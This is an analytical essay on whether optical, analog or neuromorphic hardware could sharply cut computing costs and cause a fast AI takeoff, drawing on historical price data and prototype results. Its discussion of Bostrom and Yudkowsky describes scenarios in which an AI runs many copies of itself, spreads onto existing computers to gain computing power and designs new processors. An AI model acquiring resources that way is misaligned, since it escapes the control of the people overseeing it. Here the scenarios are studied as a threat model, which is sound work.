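# Could new computing hardware cause a sudden jump in price-performance and a fast AI takeoff?

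## What counts as a sudden jump in computing hardware, and why might it matter for AI?

Almost all of today's computers are digital machines that run on silicon chips, and the price of their computation has fallen for decades. AI depends heavily on that fall, because training a system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations and every later use takes more. Engineers are also developing optical computers, which do arithmetic with light; analog computers, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages; and neuromorphic computers, which imitate the way nerve cells signal to one another. If one of these replaced today's chips and quickly made computation far cheaper, AI developers could do at once what they had expected to do over many years. AI might then advance too quickly for governments, companies and researchers to keep up.

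### The basic terms

A computing paradigm is the physical basis and basic design of a computer. Vacuum tubes were one paradigm, digital silicon chips are another, and light-based circuits would be a third. The usual unit of work in AI is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second.

Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, for example FLOP/s per dollar. Energy efficiency is how much computation a joule of energy buys. The two can come far apart. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, draws one kilowatt and runs for four years on electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity comes to about $3,500. A rival chip with the same price and speed but a hundred times the energy efficiency would save nearly all of that, and yet the total bill would fall by only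 about a tenth. (Energy matters more where the supply of electricity limits how many chips a company can run.)

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it from when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult to when a machine far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. For the hardware question, a takeoff counts as fast if it doesn't leave society time to respond in stages. Many of Bostrom's moderate takeoffs are therefore fast too, since he thinks they would leave no time to build new political systems or security arrangements.

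A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power much larger than a newly developed AI needs. Bostrom thinks one is likely. By the time somebody writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Ordinary growth in computing power will produce an overhang, without any jump in hardware, if the software arrives late enough. A sudden fall in the price of computation could enlarge the overhang, provided the new machines were in place before the software was written.

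### The argument as a chain

The case for a takeoff set off by new hardware has four steps:

1. A new computing paradigm works.
2. It makes computation in general much cheaper, and not only one kind of calculation.
3. AI developers soon have far more computation than before.
4. AI capability then rises faster than anyone can respond.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A light-based chip might multiply numbers very quickly but be useless for a computer's other work. A machine that was cheap for every purpose might still take a decade to mass-produce.

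Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the main early writers on fast takeoff, both give reasons to think that much more computing power could bring rapid gains in capability. They say much less about where a sudden supply of cheap computation would come from, so neither defends the whole chain of argument.

In Bostrom's analysis, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to it, meaning the amount of skilled design effort, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. He argues that hardware recalcitrance will probably be low once the software has reached human level, because the owner can run more copies of the program or run it on faster machines. He finds it less clear whether extra hardware would also make each copy smarter. In the short term, computing power grows in proportion to spending, so a system that first ran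 on a personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Later, the price of computing would rise as digital minds took up more of the world's machines. New factories and better technology would then add to the supply, but these normally take several years.

The closest Bostrom comes to describing a hardware jump is a one-off gain of "one or two orders of magnitude", a factor of 10 to 100, from customized chips. That gain applies to one kind of program, so it doesn't show that computation in general would become cheaper. For the general price, he relies on a steady trend, the version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. He also doubts that expanding computing power would always be easy, because the first human-level machine might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, at a time when Moore's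 law had expired.

A small calculation in the book shows how a takeoff could be fast with no jump at all. Let I stand for the capability of an AI and c for the effort that people put into improving it, which stays constant. At first capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software progress together. Bostrom then lets the AI add effort equal to its own capability, which gives

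dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Once the AI contributes as much as the people do, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The curve goes to infinity at 18 months, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would take effect before then.

Bostrom does not work out what a hardware jump could add, but the same equation gives a rough idea. If new hardware multiplied I by 100 when the AI's contribution drew level, the time left on the curve would shrink from 18 months to about eight days. This result depends entirely on assuming that a hundred times the hardware gives a hundred times the capability, which nothing in the equation supports.

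Progress can be fast without being sudden. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if capability, or its rate of change, rises in a step, whereas a single steep curve is enough for progress to be fast. Bostrom's calculation without the added hardware produces a steep curve. The hardware argument requires a sudden drop in the price of computation and a further reason to think the effects on AI would also be abrupt.

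Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comes closer to that further argument. He starts with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which each neutron went on to produce an average of k more. The reaction dies away if k is below one but grows by itself if k is above one, and adding bricks raises k. Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would similarly lead to more than one further improvement. He thinks an AI design might cross that threshold "just by adding vastly more computing power", for example if an incautious group, excited by early results, ran a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much hardware.

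This supports the last step of the chain, and it would apply whether the extra computation came from a new paradigm or from a very large budget. Yudkowsky puts no number on it and says he sees very little way to get one. Elsewhere in the same report, he writes that Moore's law will probably not play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, partly because he expects better algorithms to matter more. He also argues that an AI seeking more computing power would do better to spread onto existing machines than to wait for factories to produce a new generation of chips. This second reason applies directly to a new paradigm, which would begin with almost no machines in existence. Bostrom's timescales support the same point, since the quick expansion in his account also comes from buying or renting existing computers.

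New kinds of hardware appear late in Yudkowsky's account of an explosion. In his illustrative scenario, an AI first improves its own software and obtains more of the existing hardware. It then becomes able to design molecular machinery, which it uses to build much faster processors. Bostrom likewise expects superintelligence to shorten the years it normally takes to develop new chip technology and build new factories. In both cases the takeoff leads to the new hardware, the reverse of the order the chain requires.

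A later chapter of Bostrom's book links hardware supply more directly to the speed of takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, faster hardware progress probably means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion and less opportunity to respond. This reasoning covers the third and fourth steps, but for hardware progress in general rather than for a jump. Participants in an earlier session, *Superintelligence 6*, objected that developers would probably have used up any overhang before they reached human-level AI.

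### The missing section on hardware

The work of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, bears on the second step. In February 2018, Katja Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* introduced the group's collection of reasons to expect discontinuous progress near the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The collection, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, reviews about a dozen arguments and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open.

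AI Impacts' page discusses hardware as part of an argument that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. If researchers already have that algorithm, they only need enough hardware to run it. AI Impacts notes that some people expect sudden progress from this, and refers the reader to a "forthcoming section" on discontinuity in hardware. The page had no such section as of August 2026. The wiki version, last updated in May 2020, also describes the section as forthcoming, and AI Impacts does not appear to have published it anywhere else.

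In its review, AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they approached AGI. A discontinuity would then require a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, and the group knows of no particular reason to expect one unless something else changes suddenly first. A new computing paradigm that cut the price of computation a hundredfold would be such a reason, but the review does not discuss how likely that is.

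### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrives. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

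The subtraction excludes jumps that only bring a technology back to its trend. For example, if a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in one day, AI Impacts (2019) does not count this as a discontinuity.

Price-performance has tended to grow by a percentage each year and not by a fixed amount, so the sum needs logarithms. At an annual growth rate g, price-performance multiplies by (1 + g) every year, and after n years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power n. Setting that equal to the jump and solving for n gives

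size in years = ln J / ln(1 + g) − t

where J is the ratio of the new value to the last recorded one and t is the number of years since that record. Take a growth rate of 49% a year as an illustration. A 100-fold jump is worth 4.61 / 0.399, or about 11.5 years. If the last data point was two years old, the discontinuity shrinks to 9.5 years and no longer counts as moderate.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on the earlier trend. It assumes that no time has passed since the last data point.

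| Earlier growth in price-performance | Worth of a 100-fold jump | Jump needed for 10 years | Jump needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months (59% a year) | just under 10 years | 102-fold | about 10^20-fold |
| 49% a year | 11.5 years | 54-fold | about 2 × 10^17-fold |
| Tenfold every 10 years (26% a year) | 20 years | 10-fold | 10-billion-fold |
| Tenfold every 16 years (15% a year) | 32 years | 4.2-fold | 1.8-million-fold |

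Deciding what the earlier trend was is partly a matter of judgment. If progress was nearly flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* allows the analyst to compare a 1992 data point with the steep period alone. Including the flat decades would lower the past rate and make the same data point look more surprising.

In a fast-moving trend, then, even a very large jump amounts to relatively few years of progress. Suppose the price of all computation fell fifty-fold overnight, after a long period of 49% annual growth. A developer with a fixed hardware budget could then buy fifty times as much computing power, but the jump would equal only 9.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is short of a moderate discontinuity. Bostrom's one-off gain from customized chips would also fall short, at between 5 and 10 years of progress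 against his own version of Moore's law. A large discontinuity is practically out of reach at such rates, because it would require a machine roughly a hundred million billion times better than the last one.

A slow trend makes the threshold easy to pass. If price-performance improves tenfold every 16 years, a jump of a little over fourfold is enough, and a developer could get the same increase in computing power by spending about four times as much. So finding several discontinuities in the historical record of price-performance would not show that any was big enough to matter for a takeoff, nor would finding none rule out past disruptive jumps in computing. Judging that also requires knowing how large each improvement was and how long it took to reach the people who buy computers.

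## Has the cost of computing ever jumped?

None of the long price series shows computing in general becoming a hundred times cheaper within a year or two. The closest thing to a jump came in the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Even then, the clearest change was that progress sped up, from almost nothing to more than 50% a year.

### The long record

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, compiled the most detailed series of computing costs and revised it several times. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that the performance a dollar buys had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940. For each machine, he estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation, including purchase and running costs and adjusting for inflation. He had to change the standard as computers changed, rating the earliest devices by how fast they could add, mid-century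 machines by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and modern ones by test programs.

Chaining such different measures together could have introduced a large error, so he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil by that direct test, and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index.

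Growth was much faster in some decades than in others. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) estimates growth at 67% a year in the 1940s, about 30% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 80% from 1990 to 2001. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) uses data on more machines and finds that growth was slowest between 1975 and 1985, at about 24% a year. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

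Other researchers get similar long-run figures. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares Nordhaus's work with a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and a 2014 one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nordhaus and Muehlhauser and Rieber both built on data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. (Nordhaus found some of Moravec's figures inaccurate and went back to the original sources.)

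AI Impacts found much slower progress from 2011 to 2017 in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that then offered the most computation per dollar. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s. In the newest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, progress is back near the long-run average.

| Series | Period | Growth in price-performance per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
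|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | 1940–2001 | 55% | 5 years |
| Nordhaus, 2007 version | 1945–1980 | 45% | 6 years |
| Nordhaus, 2007 version | after 1980 | 90% | 3.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second | 1940s–2000s | 51% | 5.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s | 1940s–2000s | 35% | 7.7 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | 56% | 5 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs | 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 10–16 years |
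| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 6 years |

Epoch AI's figure is narrower than Nordhaus's. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them, in constant dollars. It then fitted an exponential curve to the 12 quarters and found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

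Growth within those three years was very uneven. It was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Over the longer period from 2016 to 2025, growth also averaged 49% a year, with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, giving about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. The faster recent growth might look like a jump to somebody who saw only 2024 and 2025.

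### The arrival of electronic machines

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil hold that price-performance follows a smooth curve even when the underlying technology changes, with a new technology continuing the trend as the old one nears its limits. Kurzweil supports this view with his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, which plots calculations per second per $1,000. If they are right, we should expect any successful optical or analog machines to continue the trend rather than break it.

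The later changes of paradigm fit this well. Nordhaus describes progress after the switch to electronics as "virtually unbroken", and his list of machines illustrates this. The Apple II of 1977, an early personal computer with a microprocessor, supplied a standard unit of computing for $0.0061 at 1996 prices, compared with $0.0063 for a large IBM mainframe of 1975. The record for transistors is similar. A Japanese transistor computer of 1956, the ETL Mark III, was a little over twice as good value as the best vacuum-tube machine of that year, but its 1957 successor was worse value than either.

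The hard case is the 1940s. Mechanical calculators and machines built from relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes) then gave way to vacuum tubes, which switch current with no moving parts. These are some of the costs in Nordhaus's 2002 list:

| Machine | Year | Technology | Cost per standard unit of computing (1996 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | 1890 | pencil and paper | 16,400 |
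| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | electromechanical | 889 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | relays | 1,360 |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer | 1942 | vacuum tubes | 322 |
| Colossus | 1943 | vacuum tubes | 118 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | relays | 15,200 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | vacuum tubes | 65 |
| IBM 604 | 1948 | vacuum tubes | 15 |

Whether ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was a jump in price-performance depends on which machine it is compared with. Its price-performance was about 230 times that of the Harvard Mark I from two years earlier, but the Mark I was barely cheaper per calculation than a clerk. ENIAC was 14 times better than the best pre-war machine, a tabulator from 1907, but that gain took 39 years. It was five times better than the Atanasoff–Berry Computer from four years earlier.

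Putting that fivefold gain into years of earlier progress gives wildly different answers, because nobody can say with confidence how fast progress was before the war. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data suggest a tenfold gain every 20 years, which would make ENIAC a discontinuity of about 10 years. Nordhaus's 2007 figures suggest growth of about 1% a year, which would make it about 140 years. In his 2002 version the pre-war trend is slightly negative, and then the calculation gives no answer at all. The underlying data are shaky too. Nordhaus warns that estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and a fivefold gap is not much larger than that. If Colossus counts, ENIAC's gain over the best earlier machine falls to less than twofold. (Colossus was built to break ciphers, so its rating as a general calculator means little.)

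The change in growth rate is much easier to see. From the Atanasoff–Berry Computer to the IBM 604, a small commercial machine, the cost of computing fell 22-fold in six years, which means price-performance grew 67% a year. That matches Nordhaus's estimate for the decade as a whole, and cost fell in several steps, each between twofold and fivefold. His 2007 paper reports a "discontinuity", by which he means a change in growth rate, and dates it most probably to 1944. His regression lets the slope of the curve change at set dates but doesn't let the curve jump, so a sudden drop in cost would show up only as a few years of steep decline.

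In the 1940s, computing speed rose far more abruptly than price-performance. ENIAC was about 130 times as fast as the Atanasoff–Berry Computer but cost 56 times as much to build, adjusted for inflation. In the 2007 data, the median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median from 1900 to 1939, while the cost of a calculation fell only 3.6-fold.

I would not call the curve smooth through the 1940s, as Moravec and Kurzweil do, but the break was mostly a change in the growth rate rather than a sudden jump. Such a change can matter a great deal over time, but it still gives people years to react. At 67% a year, the fastest growth of that decade, a hundredfold fall in cost takes nine years.

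### Large gains on narrow tasks

Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, counted punched cards by category. In a government test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, far faster than any other method. But it could not subtract, multiply or divide, and on Nordhaus's general measure its price-performance was only twice that of a clerk.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, went through a similar change. Researchers first ran them on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, and later moved them to GPUs, which were designed for graphics and do many simple calculations at once. AI Impacts found that by 2017 GPUs were substantially cheaper per FLOP/s than CPUs, supercomputers or rented computing. A developer who switched therefore got a one-off gain on top of the yearly trend. AI Impacts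 tracked GPUs alone, so its series doesn't show how large that gain was.

The gain also depended on the type of arithmetic. GPU makers were improving single-precision calculation, which uses shorter numbers and is enough for graphics. In double precision, which many scientific programs need, performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then got worse. Some chips were up to 32 times slower in double precision than in single precision.

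Chips designed specifically for AI have taken this further. In Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e gave about six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, the chip that dominated sales. At 49% a year, that is less than five years of progress. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia charges its customers. The new TPU also made up only about half a percent of that quarter's spending, so it hardly moved the average.

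Bitcoin mining is the most extreme case of specialization. Miners compete to compute one mathematical function, a hash, as many times as possible. They began with CPUs, moved to GPUs and by 2013 were buying chips that could compute only this function and were useless for running a spreadsheet or training a neural network. Hashing per dollar may well have jumped, but the studies of computing costs don't track it, so there is no comparable figure in years.

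### How common are jumps in other technologies?

The discontinuity investigation by AI Impacts covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The group found a discontinuity of at least 100 years in 15 of them. In 12 the earlier trend was also clear enough for the break to stand out, which AI Impacts calls a "robust" discontinuity. Ten events produced all of these:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
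- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. The case studies do not include the price-performance of computing. The group studied computing costs separately and reported growth rates but no discontinuities.

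The closest comparison is telecommunications, where optical fibre replaced copper and light replaced electrical signals. AI Impacts looked at the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, and at the capacity of all telecommunications technologies multiplied by the distance they could cover, from 1840 to 2015. Neither measure ever jumped by as much as 10 years of progress at its previous rate. But both measure performance rather than price, and when a trend is growing fast, even a large jump can amount to less than 10 years of progress.

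Jumps turned up mostly in single features:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a discontinuity of 10 years or more | With one of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| A product's overall performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

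One reason is that engineers can push a single feature a long way if they sacrifice the others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives several examples. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

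Nuclear weapons show the sharpest contrast between progress in performance and progress in price-performance. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

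Price-performance is more like explosive power per dollar than explosive power per kilogram, because it takes price into account. It is still an incomplete measure of value, since a chip can be cheap per operation but hard to program.

Grace describes another way a jump could happen, without any sacrifice. Aircraft became faster year by year after 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane flew the whole distance about four times as fast as the best liner. A new kind of computer could likewise improve for years without affecting the general price of computing, then enter the market well ahead once it was accurate or versatile enough. The transistor and the microprocessor did not arrive that way, but two cases are too few to rule it out.

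The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common discontinuities are without starting from likely candidates. He reviewed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity and another 13 might have. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%). He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated a roughly 10% chance that a given technology ever has a large, robust discontinuity. For technologies that do have one, he put the chance at about 1% a year.

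A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects measured different stages of selection. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising enough to investigate, while AI Impacts had measured how many promising cases are confirmed on investigation. Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies had been through both stages, and three of those eight had large, robust discontinuities. The researcher still thought the true rate for a single technology was lower, because a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, and a jump in any of them counts as a jump for the whole category. Sempere checked this by splitting his list into broad and narrow categories, and found big discontinuities in 24% of each.

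Computing is a broad category, and Sempere's method would count a jump in any part of it. For example, he defended treating the transistor as a discontinuity partly because one type was much easier to miniaturize than another. The same transition is hard to find in Nordhaus's cost figures.

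## What have optical, analog, neuromorphic and other new machines achieved?

No test described below shows a new kind of machine running a large AI model more cheaply than GPUs do. Several machines run small neural networks, and a few may use far less energy for one part of the work. The largest reported gains come from simulations or from projections for machines that nobody has built.

A neural network spends most of its computation on one operation. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies every number by a weight w that the network learned in training, and adds up the products:

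y_j = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … + w_jn x_n

The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the list on. On a GPU, digital circuits do the arithmetic, but the weights must first come from separate memory chips. Moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026). Designers of new machines therefore try to make the multiplication more efficient, to keep the weights where the arithmetic happens, or both.

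### Multiplying with light

A filter that lets through 30% of the light multiplies its brightness by 0.3. If several beams then fall on one pixel of a camera, the pixel produces a current in proportion to their total, which is an addition. Parmigiani and Chu (2024), in *Analog optical computing for sustainable AI and beyond*, use this picture to explain the optical computer that they and their colleagues built at Microsoft. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe how it runs a network:

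1. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine with a brightness that represents the input numbers.
2. Lenses spread the light of each LED along one row of a modulator, similar to the chip in a digital projector, whose pixels hold the weights.
3. Light detectors add up what comes from each column and turn it into an electrical signal.
4. Analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the LEDs.

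One trip around this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The signals go round until they settle, and the machine converts them into digital numbers only after that. The repetition also reduces the effect of noise, because each trip pulls the signals back towards the same final values.

The prototype sorted images of clothing and handwritten digits, using 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It reached 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks one after another. The 256-weight version gave the same answer as a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images, and it was slightly more accurate than a simple digital network of the same size. An ordinary computer did the training and handled the first and last layers. The first layer alone had 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the 256 in the optical part.

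Microsoft's headline figure of 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule is a projection for a machine much larger than the prototype. The latest GPUs achieve at most 4.5 trillion. Kalinin and colleagues assume the larger machine would have 25 optical modules, holding 100 million weights and drawing 800 watts in total. They also assume its components would work at about 2 gigahertz, whereas the prototype's LEDs reach 200 megahertz.

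Other optical processors guide light through channels on a chip. One common component, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam in two and then recombines it. Delaying one half changes how much the two waves reinforce or cancel each other, which sets how much light comes out. Farmakidis, Dong and Bhaskaran explain in *Integrated Photonic Neuromorphic Computing* that a mesh of interferometers can carry out any matrix multiplication. Another approach gives each number its own colour of light, weakens each colour by the right amount, and adds them up with a single detector.

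Lightmatter, an American company, has run far larger networks with light than Microsoft has. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, its processor can run the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), by Liu, Hua and colleagues at the rival firm Lightelligence, reports that without retraining, the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard test with small images.

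Its energy efficiency is less impressive. The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. That is less than a fifth of the GPU figure in Microsoft's comparison. GPUs would still be well ahead at 16 bits, where they typically do about half as many operations as at 8. This is partly because optical components are sensitive to temperature, so Lightmatter needs dedicated circuits to stabilize each of the roughly one million in its processor.

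Lightelligence's machine, PACE, multiplies its input by a 64 × 64 table of weights in three nanoseconds. Liu and colleagues report that it solved certain optimization problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs, but running a language model is a different task.

### Adding currents in memory

An electronic memory can do the same sum without light. Engineers arrange memory cells in a grid and store each weight as a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. They apply the inputs to the rows as voltages V. Each cell multiplies, because the current through it equals voltage times conductance. The currents from one column then flow into a shared wire, where they add up:

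I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_nj V_n

The weights stay in the grid. IBM has built a 64-core chip of this kind that can run deep neural networks, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*.

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware design for attention, the step in which a language model compares the current token (a word or part of one) with earlier tokens. The stored numbers change with every new token, so the design uses memory that is quick to rewrite, with cells that hold each value as charge on a capacitor. One grid of cells compares the new token with the stored ones, and circuits turn the resulting currents into pulses of different lengths. A second grid uses those pulses to combine information from the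 earlier tokens, and only the final result is converted to digital form.

The design works at very low precision, with 4-bit inputs, 3-bit stored values and 5-bit outputs. To test whether a language model could work at this precision, the team simulated GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. After further training to suit the hardware, it averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for the original.

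Leroux and colleagues estimate that their design would compute attention 100 times faster than Nvidia's H100, using 70,000 times less energy. These figures come from circuit simulations, not a finished chip, and the researchers note that large savings for a whole model would also require improving its other parts.

Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, propose a sensible standard for such comparisons. They would speak of "soft analog supremacy" if an analog machine beats the best digital one on a fully specified task, at a stated error tolerance and with all overheads included. They offer the attention result as a claim of this kind. It is a generous reading, since a simulated circuit has not yet met all the overheads of a real one. (Manea is an author of both papers.)

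### Computing only when signals arrive

In a spiking network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its inputs. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief signal, called a spike, and resets the total. A neuromorphic chip saves energy by doing no arithmetic for neurons that receive no input. Intel designed its Loihi 2 chip for such networks. The chip stores the weights next to the small processors that use them.

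Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the chip. They chose an unusual design in which every weight is either zero or the same size, positive or negative, so additions and subtractions can replace multiplication. About 35% of the weights are zero and need no computation. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals, the model lost no accuracy in a test on a GPU.

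The team put one block of the model on a Loihi 2 chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary measurements. The table gives their figures for one user and a sequence of 16,000 tokens. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and Qwen2 is a conventional language model of similar size.

| Model and machine | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: energy per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: energy per token |
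|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model on Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 6,632 | 0.0037 J |
| Same model on an H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 J | 84,600 | 0.0009 J |
| Qwen2 (500M) on a Jetson | 12.6 | 1.2 J | 3,617 | 0.0053 J |

Loihi 2 does well at generating text, where a model produces one token at a time. But a data centre would normally use an H100 to serve many users at once rather than one, so that each read of the weights from memory served all of them. When the H100 could handle many tokens at once, while processing a long text, it was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy. The comparison with the Jetson also favours Loihi 2, because the Jetson ran a better model, Qwen2, which averaged 51% on language tests, compared with about 40% for the model on Loihi 2.

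### Noise-driven chips, fixed models and quantum computers

Thermodynamic chips use the electrical noise that other chips are designed to suppress. Their circuits flip at random between 0 and 1, and the weights change the odds, so the chip produces random samples that follow a learned pattern. The start-up Extropic estimated in 2025 that such a chip could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. This estimate also came from analyzing a design, not from a finished machine.

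Another start-up, Taalas, builds a particular model into the circuits of a digital chip. The chip then doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory, but a new model requires a new chip.

Quantum computers are a weak candidate for neural networks, which mostly need huge numbers of simple multiplications on ordinary data. Ulmann and colleagues expect quantum computers to have their main impact on specific problems, most notably in chemistry and materials science. Today's quantum machines are also small and error-prone.

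### Why a large gain shrinks in a complete system

Most analog machines work alongside digital ones, so they have to convert signals between the two forms. In a network with many layers, these conversions can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation, a problem engineers call the "ADC wall", after the analog-to-digital converter. Microsoft avoids most of the conversions by keeping the signals analog until they settle, and Leroux and colleagues do so by passing pulses from one grid to the next. Both methods limit the kinds of network the hardware can run.

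Because of noise, analog circuits need more energy and area to compute more precisely. According to Ulmann and colleagues, both can grow exponentially with the number of bits. If each extra bit doubled the energy, going from 4 to 8 bits would multiply it by 16. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers, down to 4 bits in some cases, which suits analog machines but also makes digital chips cheaper to run.

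The weights also have to fit into the machine. Microsoft thinks its design could hold up to 2 billion weights, using as many as 1,000 optical modules. A model too large for the hardware has to go through it in pieces, which brings back the memory traffic the design was meant to remove. In some analog memories, rewriting the weights is slow, uses a lot of energy and wears out the cells. Lightmatter concedes that data transfer would still limit efficiency even if computing used almost no energy. The company now focuses on optical links between chips rather than its optical processor.

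A short calculation shows how much the remaining work matters. If a new device speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the device handles 90% of the work. If it is 100 times as fast, the whole job runs 9.2 times as fast. If it is infinitely fast, the gain is still only tenfold, because the other 10% takes as long as before. The same reasoning applies to energy. If attention accounted for 30% of a language model's energy use, even a 70,000-fold saving on attention would cut the total by at most 30%.

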